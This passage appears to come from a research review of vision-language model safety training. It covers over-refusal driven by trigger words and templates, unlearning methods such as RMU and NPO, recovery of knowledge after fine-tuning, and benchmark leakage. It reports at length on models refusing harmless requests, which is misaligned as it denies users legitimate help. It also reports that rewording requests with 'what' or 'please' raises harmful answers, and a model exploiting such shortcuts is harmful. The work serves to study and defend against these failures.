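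This is good evidence that associations in the training data cause over-refusal and that a small amount of well-chosen data can weaken them. But Xue and colleagues changed whole requests rather than opening words, and their models did not accept images.

### Other requests and other trigger words

A model can over-refuse even when nobody has changed the requests' wording. The mixed LLaVA model refused 4.48% of VLGuard's harmless requests as written, but 68.68% of the harmless requests in SPA-VL, the preference dataset. The original LLaVA refused 14.72% of the SPA-VL requests, so some of them must look risky. Safety training raised that rate by 54 percentage points, and a developer who tested only on VLGuard would have missed nearly all of that increase.

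The subject matter of the requests is a more likely cause of those refusals than the opening word. SPA-VL asks safety-related questions about its pictures, and VLGuard contains no harmful picture with a question that the model should answer. Most requests in SPA-VL's training set begin with "what", and if its test requests do too, a model that had learned VLGuard's pattern should answer them. Still, rewording the requests to open with "share" raised refusals to 98.87%.

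Training on SPA-VL produces different trigger words from training on VLGuard. Chen and colleagues tested a LLaVA-1.5-7B model preference-trained on 30,000 SPA-VL examples. Opening a harmless request with "what" raised its refusal rate from about 39% to nearly 79%, whereas in the VLGuard models "what" made answers more likely. Opening a harmful request with "please" raised the SPA-VL model's rate of harmful answers from about 12% to nearly 30%.

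The meaning of "what" can't easily explain that reversal because it is the same in both datasets, which suggests that the effect depends on the training data. The mechanism is less clear than for VLGuard. Chen and colleagues chose "please" because it is rare in SPA-VL and "what" because it is common, but a common word is a useful shortcut only if it appears more often with one kind of response. In SPA-VL, "what" appears with both. It is also odd that adding "what" doubled the refusals if most of the requests already opened with it. Some of that change may come from the paraphrasing itself.

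### Why training favours easy features

VLGuard's requests contain plenty of information about harm besides their opening words. The usual explanation for why a model would still rely on the opening word is simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple patterns first. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026; a different team from LLaVA's) applies this idea to refusals in text-only reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

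Their argument uses a simplified model with two kinds of input. $C$ stands for what the user intends, and $S$ for superficial features such as keywords or formatting. The model's output is a weighted sum of the two:

$$\hat{Y} = \theta_C^\top C + \theta_S^\top S$$

Let $e$ be the error signal, which grows with the gap between the output and the target. At each step, training changes the weights $\theta_C$ in proportion to $eC$ and the weights $\theta_S$ in proportion to $eS$. Harmful intent takes many forms, so $C$ varies a lot between examples and the changes to $\theta_C$ partly cancel out. $S$ hardly varies, so the changes to $\theta_S$ mostly point the same way and add up quickly. Liu and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio, where $g$ is the gradient for one set of weights:

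$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[g] \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\operatorname{Var}(g))}$$

The ratio is much higher for the superficial features, so the model learns them first.

How much training improves $\theta_C$ depends on the targets. In mathematics, every problem has its own solution, and no superficial feature can predict them all, so the error $e$ stays large and training has to keep improving $\theta_C$. Refusals look much alike, so the superficial features can bring $e$ close to zero. Because both updates contain $e$, $\theta_C$ then almost stops changing, an effect known as gradient starvation.

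If a model only decides whether to refuse and is trained with cross-entropy loss, its error on a request it should refuse is 1 minus the probability it gives to refusing. A model that starts at 0.5 has an error of 0.5. If a keyword raises that probability to 0.99, the error falls to 0.01, and each such example changes the weights for intent only a fiftieth as much as before.

Liu and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a theorem, and it leaves out the harmless examples. If $S$ were nearly constant across the whole training set, it could not help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Retain data should therefore leave some of the error in place. In the invented example above, 300 of the 3,000 requests break the opening-word rule, and a model has to learn something else to get them right. Incomplete starvation would be consistent with the behavior of the mixed LLaVA model,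 which reacts strongly to "what" but still refuses most of the harmful requests that begin with it.

The effect should be stronger when refusals are more alike. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Refuse without Refusal* by training text-only models on the same harmful requests with different target responses. Llama-3.1-8B properly answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on a stock refusal followed by an explanation, and 71% after training on the explanation alone. It answered 2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark after either kind of training, but in another the figure rose from 2% to 6% when the stock refusal was removed.

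The stock phrase evidently contributes to over-refusal, but uniformity can't be the whole reason. Training on the stock phrase with no explanation gives the most uniform targets, so it should have produced the worst result if uniformity alone determined over-refusal. Instead, the model answered 48% of the harmless questions, more than it did after training on the phrase and explanation together.

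Liu and colleagues found two kinds of shortcut in their reasoning models, one of which relies on formatting. Chat models receive each request inside a template, a fixed wrapper of markers and sometimes instructions, and safety training nearly always includes it. After supervised fine-tuning on safe responses, a 7B model defended against 99.04% of the harmful requests in one benchmark with the template, but only 77.74% of the same requests without it.

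The other shortcut relies on keywords. To test for it, researchers had GPT-4o write a harmless partner for each of 150 harmful requests, using the same sensitive words, for example in a question about defending a computer system. A model trained to refuse by reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores the model's own answers, defended against 98.67% of the harmful requests but failed to give a fully helpful answer to 94.67% of the harmless ones. Those failures include answers with unnecessary warnings as well as refusals, but the model's responses clearly depended far more on the words than on their purpose.

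The keyword test did not include a model trained by supervised fine-tuning alone. On three standard over-refusal benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning raised the 7B model's average refusal of harmless requests from 1.67% to 48.67%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 74.33%. Simply replacing supervised training with reinforcement learning does not eliminate over-refusal, and here it increased it.

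The two shortcuts seem to develop at different times. During the first 40 steps of a reinforcement-learning run, the model's dependence on the template grew. From step 40 to about step 100, that dependence shrank while refusals of harmless requests kept rising, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a shift from relying on formatting to relying on keywords. After that, the model was getting almost the maximum reward, which left little for training to correct. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that in a separate supervised run on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small text-only model, the probability of refusing even ordinary requests reached about 10% in the early and middle stages.

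DeShortcut-Align tries to remove both shortcuts. It blanks out each word of a harmful request in turn to find the words that most affect the refusal, much as Chen and colleagues did. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests using those words, and the method adds them to the training data with helpful answers. To address the formatting shortcut, it also trains the model to refuse harmful requests when the model cannot attend to the template.

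Removing either part of the method brings back the problem that part addresses. In the supervised version, defence rates with and without the template differed by an average of 3.57 points under the full method and 14.35 points without the formatting step. Over-refusal averaged 33.67% under the full method and 48.00% without the additional harmless requests. These experiments are closer to a causal test than a count of words in a dataset is, because they change the training and measure the effect.

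Their results also suggest that finding the exact trigger words matters less than the theory implies. Without the formatting step, harmless requests built around the most influential words reduced over-refusal from 48.67% to 28.00%. Requests built around randomly chosen words from the same harmful requests reduced it to 35.33%, about two thirds of the improvement. Much of the benefit apparently came from giving the model more harmless examples with vocabulary from harmful ones. Using the most influential words did preserve safety better, with an average defence rate of 85.86% compared with 80.22% for random words.

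On the paired test, the reinforcement-learning version of the method cut failures on harmless requests from 94.67% to 32.67%. But GPT-4o wrote those test requests by the same procedure as the training examples, so they favor the method, just as VLGuard's test set favors models trained on VLGuard. Liu and colleagues say they have not yet studied models that accept images as input.

### What is known about newer models

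Chen and colleagues tested only LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 design, in its 7B and 13B sizes. No one appears to have published results of the opening-word test on a newer vision-language model. A stronger model might rely less on the first word, or it might learn the pattern in VLGuard just as easily.

The gap matters because researchers still train on VLGuard. *DailySafe* (November 2026), a benchmark of safety in everyday conversations with pictures, fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on the full training set. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Rong and colleagues in which fine-tuning on VLGuard raised the reasoning version's refusals of harmless requests from 21.0% to 95.0% on MOSSBench, a picture-based over-refusal test. VLGuard can evidently still cause severe over-refusal in a newer model, but this result does not show whether opening words are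 responsible, since too few harmless training examples can have a similar effect.

Newer vision-language models do react to other features unrelated to harm. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) tested four commercial models and seven with downloadable weights, and found that attaching an image could raise refusals of borderline requests by 23 to 51 points. The effect persisted when the request included an instruction to ignore the image, and one model reacted even when the text mentioned an attachment that wasn't there. Some of the models showed no such effect, so safety training doesn't inevitably cause it.

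Single words also still affect refusals in recent text-only models. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight models, including several Qwen3.5 models and one Gemma 4 model, by adding one unrelated harmful-sounding word to requests the models had previously answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model. In Qwen3.5-4B, they rose by 32 points with the word at the start of the request, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end, so the opening position had no special importance.

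Refusing more often when a request contains a word like "bomb" may be partly reasonable, because "bomb" carries more information about harm than a word like "share" does. Zhang and colleagues added the words with the strongest effect to harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, and the refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words of similar length. In 98.6% of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request.

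## Training without refusal labels

Chen and colleagues trace the reaction to opening words to the refusal labels, so they train without those labels. They use machine unlearning, a group of methods that try to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Researchers had mostly applied it to vision-language models to protect privacy, for example by making a model unable to name the person in a photograph. A few had tried it for safety, in one case using only text.

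The objective is still a loss on unsafe data plus $\gamma$ times a loss on retain data, as described earlier, but the unsafe loss changes. It now falls when the model stops handling an unsafe example the way it used to, so it needs no target response such as a stock apology. Chen and colleagues adapted two such losses from text-only language models.

### RMU: scrambling the internal state

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, to remove hazardous knowledge from language models. A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer replaces a token's vector with a new one that takes in more of the context. RMU interferes partway up the stack:

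$$\ell_u(\theta; D_u) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\left[\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c \cdot v \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is an example from the unsafe data $D_u$, and $M_\theta(x)$ is the activations at the chosen layers of a model with parameters $\theta$. The vector $v$ is random but fixed throughout training, and the number $c$ sets its length. The double bars denote the distance between the two vectors, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the unsafe data.

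To build the unsafe examples, Chen and colleagues collected the original LLaVA's answers to VLGuard's harmful requests and used Llama-2-13B-Chat to pick the most harmful ones. They fed each request and its harmful answer to the model as one input. Training then moved the vectors at layers 4, 5 and 6 towards $10v$. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains that if every unsafe example reaches the same vector, the later layers receive the same input each time and cannot distinguish the examples. The model's output then has little to do with the request.

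### NPO: making the old output less likely

The other method leaves the internal state alone and works on the model's output probabilities. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which gave NPO its name, adapts preference training by dropping the chosen response and keeping only the rejected one:

$$\ell_u(\theta; D_u) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

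$\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen copy of the original. $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.6. Writing $r$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ simplifies the loss for one example to

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

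The ratio starts at 1, and the loss approaches zero as it shrinks. This floor is NPO's main advantage over gradient ascent, the simplest kind of unlearning, which reverses ordinary training and can keep lowering a probability forever. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits the floor with making NPO more stable. The strength of NPO's push on the logarithm of the ratio is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which is 1 at the start. Once the unwanted text is a hundred times less likely than before, the push has dropped to about 0.12, while gradient ascent's would still be at full strength.

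In standard NPO, $\pi$ is the probability of an answer given a request. Chen and colleagues write $\pi$ for the unsafe input alone and report that their NPO data contained only the harmful questions, so it is unclear which text their version makes less likely.

### Why the model needs something to hold on to

Both losses have a destructive solution. A model can satisfy RMU by sending every input to the random vector, and NPO by making all text improbable. The retain loss has to rule these out. Chen and colleagues found that the usual unlearning losses often made vision-language models unstable or caused them to collapse, so they used a retain loss with two terms:

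$$\ell_r(\theta; D_r) = \ell_{\text{ft}}(\theta; D_r) + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{mu,r}}(\theta; D_r)$$

$D_r$ is a mixture of LLaVA's ordinary training data and VLGuard's harmless requests with their answers. $\ell_{\text{ft}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on those answers. For RMU, the second term is the squared distance between the new model's internal vectors and the original model's on harmless examples. For NPO, the second term is the NPO formula without the minus sign in front of $\beta$, which makes the retain data more likely instead of less. The weight $\alpha$ is 1.

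In *SafeEraser* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gradient ascent without a retain loss lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's average on general benchmarks from 64.4 to 15.3. Adding a retain loss does not always prevent such collapse. In *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2025), LLaVA-1.6 still tended to collapse when trained using NPO with a retain loss, and in one example it returned an empty reply.

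### Results on LLaVA-1.5-7B

The table compares the two unlearned models with the original model and the version that had VLGuard mixed into its training. The reworded requests come from the opening-word test.

| Model | Harmful answers, original wording (%) | One "what" version (%) | Three "what" versions, any success counts (%) | Refusals of harmless requests, original wording (%) | One "share" version (%) |
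|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.25 | 74.43 | 90.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VLGuard mixed in | 0.23 | 24.66 | 54.98 | 4.48 | 91.76 |
| NPO | 2.49 | 6.99 | 12.92 | 2.51 | 11.69 |
| RMU | 1.29 | 5.06 | 10.18 | 1.25 | 7.56 |

Supervised training still has the lowest rate of harmful answers on the original requests, but rewording them reverses the order by a wide margin. The same happens on MM-SafetyBench, where three "what" versions raise RMU's rate from 2.98% to only 17.26%, about a third of the mixed model's rate.

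The reduction in over-refusal may matter more in practice because it doesn't depend on rewording the requests. The RMU model refused 18.11% of SPA-VL's harmless requests as written, only a few points more than the original model and far less than the mixed model.

The paper's abstract gives reductions of up to 60.27% in attack success rate and over 84.20% in unnecessary refusals. Both figures are differences in percentage points, and they come from different models. The first is the gap between 69.23% for a 13B model with post-hoc VLGuard training and 8.96% for the same model with RMU. The second is the gap between 91.76% and 7.56% in the table. As proportions, the reductions are 87% and 92%, which are larger than the abstract's wording suggests.

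Unlearning slightly reduces accuracy. Compared with the original, the RMU model lost 1.5 points on VQAv2 (everyday photographs), 1.3 on TextVQA (reading text in pictures), and 1.8 on ScienceQA. Its score on VizWiz (photographs taken by blind people) barely fell, but the mixed model had gained nearly three points there.

Chen and colleagues also ran both methods on random subsets of the safety data. The results for RMU were:

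| Share of safety data | Harmful answers, original wording (%) | Three "what" versions (%) | Refusals, one "share" version (%) | VQAv2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.29 | 10.18 | 7.56 | 77.04 |
| 50% | 1.74 | 10.64 | 8.01 | 77.23 |
| 25% | 3.22 | 15.43 | 4.28 | 78.01 |
| 10% | 7.51 | 22.12 | 1.97 | 78.32 |

Training on half the data works about as well as training on all of it. With a tenth, the model regains most of its lost accuracy but answers about one in thirteen harmful requests in their original wording. NPO follows the same pattern. With a tenth of the data, its rate of harmful answers is 5.17% before rewording and 18.77% after. Chen and colleagues consider even the smallest subset a better compromise than supervised training. That is doubtful for a developer whose users' harmful questions are mostly in the style of VLGuard, since the mixed model answers almost none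 of those.

### Safe because the answer is useless

An attack success rate of 1.29% suggests a model that declines. The breakdown of responses to VLGuard's harmful requests shows something else:

| Model | Harmful (%) | Irrelevant (%) | Refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.25 | 30.09 | 5.66 |
| VLGuard mixed in | 0.23 | 0 | 99.77 |
| NPO | 2.49 | 46.42 | 51.09 |
| RMU | 1.29 | 93.96 | 4.75 |

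The RMU model refuses slightly less often than the original did. It is safe almost entirely because it produces text unrelated to the request. Half of the NPO model's responses are refusals, although NPO does not train it to refuse. LLaVA's language model could already refuse before its vision training, so making the harmful response less likely may have restored that behaviour.

Someone who asks about the health supplements in VLGuard's advertisement and gets a refusal at least knows that the model won't advise on them and can go to a doctor. If the reply is unrelated text, the user can't tell whether the model declined, misread the picture or broke down, and may mistake a fluent but irrelevant reply for advice. A user whose question was legitimate and only resembled a harmful one would also have no reason to think that explaining its purpose would help.

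To give users more informative replies, Kim and colleagues trained a model to describe visible features, such as hair and clothing, instead of revealing personal details about people in photographs. A judge model rated the informativeness of these replies at 3.4 to 4.0, compared with 1.0 to 1.6 for four other unlearning methods. But the method uses target responses, which the original model wrote under special instructions, so it relies on the kind of label that Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

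RMU's low attack success rate also depends heavily on the judge. Under string matching, the rate would be 95.25% for the RMU model and 94.34% for the untouched model. String matching is clearly unsuitable here, but the judge that replaces it is biased in RMU's favour. It doesn't assess harm, and it is instructed to label vague, poorly written or nonsensical answers as irrelevant. A harmful but badly written answer could therefore be counted as safe, and RMU degrades the writing by design.

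The judge seems strict about quality. It labeled 30.09% of the original model's responses irrelevant, although that model had no training that would make its answers irrelevant. If one in ten of the RMU model's responses labeled irrelevant contained usable harmful content, its true rate of harmful responses would be about 11%. The mixed model's rate would still be 0.23%, because the judge labeled none of its responses irrelevant. The jump from 30% to 94% irrelevant is too large for the judge's bias to explain, so RMU does suppress harmful answers, but the exact figure is much less certain than two decimal places imply.

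The evaluation has a larger gap for harmless requests, where Chen and colleagues count only refusals. A model that answered a harmless "share" request with nonsense would not be counted as over-refusing, and the RMU model usually fails by producing nonsense. Its small losses in visual question answering suggest that it doesn't do this on ordinary questions, but they provide little evidence about harmless requests that resemble the unsafe data, where the risk is greatest.

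### Sorting the data is a kind of labelling

Chen and colleagues argue that unlearning prevents shortcuts because it has no safety labels for a model to associate with superficial features. However, someone still has to sort the examples into $D_u$ and $D_r$. RMU then pushes the model's activations on $D_u$ towards a random vector and keeps its activations on $D_r$ close to their original values. Any feature that separates the sets will help a model do both, including the opening words, which remain imbalanced because the sets come from VLGuard.

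RMU may even give the opening word a special role. A language model computes a token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so the vector for an opening "share" depends only on the picture, the word itself and any fixed text before it. The usual RMU loss covers every token in an unsafe example, so it pushes that vector towards the random target. LLaVA's ordinary data should weaken the association between the word and the target somewhat, since it adds many requests from outside VLGuard.

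The results suggest that the shortcut is weaker without refusal labels but still present. Opening a harmless request with "share" raised the refusal rate from 1.25% to 7.56% in the RMU model and from 2.51% to 11.69% in the NPO model. The original model's rate stayed at 0.36%. The RMU model refused harmless "share" requests more often than it refused harmful ones. With a tenth of the safety data, the rate rose from 0.72% to 1.97%, which suggests that the unsafe examples cause the increase.

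*SafeEraser* tests more directly whether refusal labels are to blame. Chen, Deng and colleagues made LLaVA-1.5 unlearn harmful answers to questions about dangerous pictures, then asked the same questions about harmless pictures. Three of the four methods they tried used no refusal labels, and the fourth trained the model to give set refusals. The 7B model failed on 100% of the harmless pictures with all four methods. They call this a refusal rate, but it presumably includes meaningless replies, because the methods without labels produced no refusals of harmful requests. They conclude that the model had forgotten the questions rather than the harmful knowledge.

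They then added harmless pictures to the training data, paired with the same questions and ordinary answers. The failure rate fell to between 28.0% and 28.9% for the methods without refusal labels and to 30.3% for the one with them. Adding this data removed about 70% of the failures, whereas removing the refusal labels made no difference to this shortcut. The experiment did not include RMU or NPO, whose losses might behave differently.

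For those two, the best evidence comes from text-only models. *Position* (2024) introduced a test that replaces one wrong option in a multiple-choice question with a term common in the unlearned data. The right answer is still there, so accuracy should not change. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found that the swap cut accuracy by 19.0% after RMU and 50.9% after one version of NPO. They compare the unlearned words to the triggers in a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a word that makes a model misbehave. Chen and colleagues make the same comparison for the word "what" after supervised training.

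After unlearning, the model's behaviour therefore still depends on particular words, though on the available measures "share" has a far smaller effect than after supervised training. Part of the improvement could come from the retain loss, which keeps the model's internal state close to the original on harmless inputs. Another part could be only apparent, because the measures count only refusals and would miss irrelevant replies. Rating the relevance of replies to harmless "share" requests would do much to separate these two possibilities.

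### Whether unlearned knowledge comes back

Chen and colleagues say that unlearning removes harmful knowledge. If it does, a little further training should not restore that knowledge, but they did not test this by retraining their unlearned models. The closest test on a vision-language model concerns faces. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget the names of three public figures while remembering seven others. They measured forgetting as the share of pictures for which the model does not give the name.

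RMU's score depended strongly on how the question was phrased. It was 54.00% for the original question, 98.00% for a reworded one and 23.33% when the question was whether the picture showed a particular named person. The untouched model scored 22.67%, 17.00% and 2.00% on the same questions. A model that had lost the link between face and name should have scored high on all three.

Lin and colleagues then trained the model on 1% of the forgotten data, at most 15 pictures, with the original model's answers as targets. RMU's score on the original question fell to 22.33%, about where it had been before unlearning, but its score on the reworded question stayed at 95.67%.

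Unrelated pictures had the opposite effect on the reworded question. After training on 200 pictures that showed none of these people, RMU's forgetting score dropped from 98.00% to 22.33%. The share of the seven other people it could name rose from 4.14% to 94.71%, so its forgetting score had been high largely because it could hardly name anyone. Lin and colleagues conclude that unrelated data mainly harms the knowledge a model should keep, which is true of most of the methods they tested but not of RMU after these 200 pictures.

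NPO seemed far more durable, with a forgetting score of 99.67% even after retraining on three quarters of the forgotten data, but the model also forgot nearly all the people it was supposed to remember. It could name only 4.71% of them before that retraining and none after it. A method that changed only the image encoder did much better at first, scoring 99.67% on forgetting and 99.14% on remembering. Its forgetting score was still 84.33% after retraining on 1% of the data but fell to 3.33% at 25%.

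Results from three faces in one small model are limited evidence about harmful advice, which draws on far more of a model's knowledge than a name does. But work on text-only models is consistent with those results. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) reports that ordinary instruction training brought back memorised news articles that were very unlikely to be in the new data. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* attributes much of RMU's effect to large amounts of junk in the model's internal state, which hide knowledge that is still there.

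Fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can also weaken refusals learned from labels. A fair comparison would repeat the safety tests on the RMU model and the mixed model after giving both the same further training.

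## When the text gives the image away

Work on unlearning also makes it unclear whether safety data needs to include pictures. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) applied unlearning to the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B using only text, then attacked the whole model with pictures. On one set of picture attacks, the share of answers that Llama Guard judged harmful fell from 75.69% to 7.52%. Unlearning on data with pictures reduced it only to 28.47% and, according to the paper, took up to six times as much computation.

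That is odd if the danger lies in what a picture shows, because the text-only training contained no pictures. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that every picture reaches the language model as tokens, so one that has learned not to produce harmful text should be safe regardless of the input. The loss also rewarded giving a stock refusal to harmful requests, so the method was partly ordinary refusal training.

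The text data was also broader than the picture data. It came from a general collection of harmful questions, while the pictures were all FigStep's images of written requests. Supervised fine-tuning on a more varied picture dataset reduced harmful answers to 7.86%, nearly the same as text-only unlearning. The experiment therefore shows that broad text data can beat narrow picture data, which is less surprising than text beating equally broad picture data.

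In *VLSBench*, published at ACL 2025, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) blame the tests, arguing that most benchmarks for vision-language models contain questions that a model can refuse based on the text alone.

### Judging the text without the picture

In one of their examples, a picture of gambling comes with a question about an online gambling site. This is the visual leakage described earlier. Hu and colleagues define it using a safety judge $J$, which labels a text $T$ and an image $I$ as safe or unsafe. An unsafe pair has visual leakage if

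$$J(T, I) = J(T)$$

The judge reaches the same verdict from the text alone. Two shares measure how common this is in a benchmark of $N$ image-text pairs. $R_1$ is the share of pairs that the judge labels unsafe, and $R_2$ is the share that it labels unsafe both with the image and from the text alone. $R_1 - R_2$ is therefore the share that the judge labels unsafe only when it sees the image.

They checked four benchmarks, first with a Llama Guard model that accepts images and then with GPT-4o.

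| Benchmark | Harmful pairs, Llama Guard (%) | Harmful only with the picture, Llama Guard (%) | Harmful pairs, GPT-4o (%) | Harmful only with the picture, GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80 | 0.40 | 75.15 | 4.95 |
| JailbreakV, unaltered requests | 65.36 | 0.36 | 89.64 | 3.57 |
| HarmBench, picture subset | 30.91 | 0.91 | 56.36 | 4.36 |
| VLSafe | 91.35 | 0.27 | 99.55 | 0.00 |

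With Llama Guard, fewer than 1% of the image-text pairs in each benchmark require the image. In SafeBench, that is two of 500 pairs.

The Llama Guard result is weaker evidence than it looks. A judge that ignored pictures would give the same verdict with and without them, so the test would show leakage in every harmful pair of any benchmark. Llama Guard may come close to ignoring them. When Hu and colleagues later tested judges on answers to their own benchmark, Llama Guard's vision model recognised only 5% of the unsafe answers, which they attribute to its failure to perceive the risk in the pictures.

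GPT-4o is a better check and identified up to twelve times as many pairs that need the picture, but these are still at most about one in thirteen of the pairs it classified as harmful. The text in the four benchmarks evidently gives the image away, though somewhat less than the headline figure of under 1% suggests.

### Text-only training passes the leaky tests

If a benchmark's questions reveal the harm, training on text alone should be enough to pass it. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 harmful text questions with safe responses written by Llama 3, plus 1,000 harmless questions with ordinary answers. They chose these numbers to match VLGuard's. They also ran preference training on SPA-VL twice, once with its pictures and once without. The table gives the share of safe responses.

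| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | JailbreakV, unaltered (%) | JailbreakV, altered (%) | SafeBench (%) | VLSafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.29 | 42.85 | 50.61 | 25.32 |
| Fine-tuning on text only | 98.21 | 93.21 | 96.40 | 99.64 |
| Fine-tuning on VLGuard | 97.85 | 66.07 | 99.20 | 95.95 |
| SPA-VL preferences, no pictures | 94.21 | 85.93 | 90.60 | 98.02 |
| SPA-VL preferences, with pictures | 98.21 | 96.07 | 96.60 | 99.91 |

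Text-only fine-tuning comes within three points of VLGuard on SafeBench and beats it on the other tests, by 27 points on JailbreakV's altered requests. But the two datasets have different questions and responses, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the pictures. The two SPA-VL runs share the same text, and removing the pictures lowered scores by 2 to 10 points, so the pictures helped a little even on leaky tests.

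Hu and colleagues also tried the unlearning method of Chakraborty and colleagues, who had reported that it preserved usefulness. The model's safety rates were above 99% on SafeBench and VLSafe, but it kept repeating itself and so scored zero on two tests of general ability. With text-only fine-tuning, the model scored 30.64 on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, compared with 29.82 before training.

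### Building questions that need the picture

VLSBench has 2,241 image-question pairs in which the question is meant to look harmless without the picture. In one, a picture of drugs and syringes accompanies a question about getting fast results with "this equipment". If the picture showed a rowing machine instead, the model should answer the same question normally.

Hu and colleagues built the pairs in four steps:

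1. GPT-4o wrote image descriptions and harmful questions about dangerous objects and situations. For existing pictures, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-72B wrote the questions.
2. GPT-4o removed the wording that revealed the harm. It then discarded questions that still leaked and those that had lost their original meaning.
3. An image generator drew the pictures from the descriptions. Qwen2-VL-72B checked each one and could ask for a new version, up to three rounds in all.
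4. GPT-4o discarded pairs that did not match or were safe, and people reviewed the rest.

The resulting dataset has 1,957 different pictures, including 1,234 made with the image generator. The pairs fall into six categories, from violence (590 pairs) to privacy (130).

VLSBench counts a response as safe if it refuses or gives a warning that identifies the risk. Warnings suit cases like the runner at the cliff edge. But VLSBench has no harmless pairs, so it cannot detect over-refusal, and a model that attached a safety warning to everything would score 100%.

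*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), which introduces a later benchmark with the same aim, tests for leakage by removing the images. Performance dropped, especially on the unsafe cases, as expected if the text alone does not reveal the risk. The same test on 200 VLSBench pairs gave mixed results. InternVL2.5-8B's safety rate fell from 17.0% to 12.5%, but Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 16.0% to 29.5%, mostly because it refused more often. It may have refused some prompts because they asked about an object it could not see.

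### Text-only training falls behind, by varying amounts

The models that did well on the leaky benchmarks did much worse on VLSBench. With GPT-4o as judge, the safety rates were:

| Model | No safety training (%) | Text-only fine-tuning (%) | VLGuard fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.60 | 13.99 | 21.26 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.65 | 14.71 | 28.03 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.77 | 67.42 | 78.39 |

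VLGuard performs best in each case, and Hu and colleagues conclude that safety training should include pictures when the text does not reveal the image's content. The strongest support comes from the SPA-VL runs on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the model scored 27.01% when trained with pictures and 13.99% when trained on the same text without them.

Both kinds of training worked poorly for the two LLaVA models. After VLGuard training, the 7B model was safe on nearly every request in VLGuard's own test but failed on almost four fifths of VLSBench. Training on VLGuard apparently doesn't teach a model to recognise the combined dangers that the dataset leaves out. Instructing the untrained model to examine the picture and consider the question's safety before answering raised its safety rate to 44.5% on a sample of 500 pairs. That is higher than either LLaVA model scored after training, so the model could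 evidently use the pictures to some extent but did not do so by default.

The paper's conclusion fits Qwen2-VL-7B less well. Text-only fine-tuning raised its rate by 54 points, which is 83% of the gain from VLGuard. The model then scored 46.51 on MM-Vet, compared with 30.27 after VLGuard training and 53.76 before either. Text alone therefore gave most of the benefit with a much smaller loss of usefulness. Most of the model's safe responses were warnings, and because the benchmark has no harmless pairs, it cannot show whether the model had learned to connect pictures with danger or had just become more cautious about everything.

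The judge's errors also matter for the smaller gaps. Human raters considered 23% of 200 GPT-4o answers safe, while the judge rated 18.5% safe. For Llama 3.2, the human figure was 22% and the judge's was 25%. Errors of this size could explain part of the 7-point difference between text-only and VLGuard training in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but hardly the 13-point difference in the larger model.

### Why VLGuard's comparison came out differently

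Zong and colleagues had already compared text-only training with VLGuard, and text-only training did badly even on their own, less demanding test. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on an existing text-only safety dataset. Both that run and the VLGuard run included the same 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples. The attack success rates were:

| Test | Before training (%) | Text-only safety data (%) | VLGuard (%) |
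|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, text requests | 6.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VLGuard, harmful request with harmless picture | 87.46 | 85.13 | 0.90 |
| VLGuard, harmful picture | 72.62 | 56.57 | 0.23 |
| FigStep | 90.40 | 87.00 | 0.00 |

The contrast with the results of Hu and colleagues is sharpest for FigStep, because SafeBench comes from the same source. Text-only fine-tuning made LLaVA safe on 96.40% of SafeBench but left it answering 87% of FigStep. Leakage can explain much of this gap. According to Hu and colleagues, SafeBench questions repeat the content of the picture. According to Zhang and colleagues (MMAligner), FigStep questions only ask the model to describe or interpret the picture, so the harmful words appear only in the image.

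Leakage cannot explain the second row of the table. In that row the picture is harmless and the request is harmful, so a model that had learned to refuse harmful text should have refused. Text-only training lowered the rate by only 2.3 points. It did better on harmful pictures, even though the text in those cases should have revealed less of the harm.

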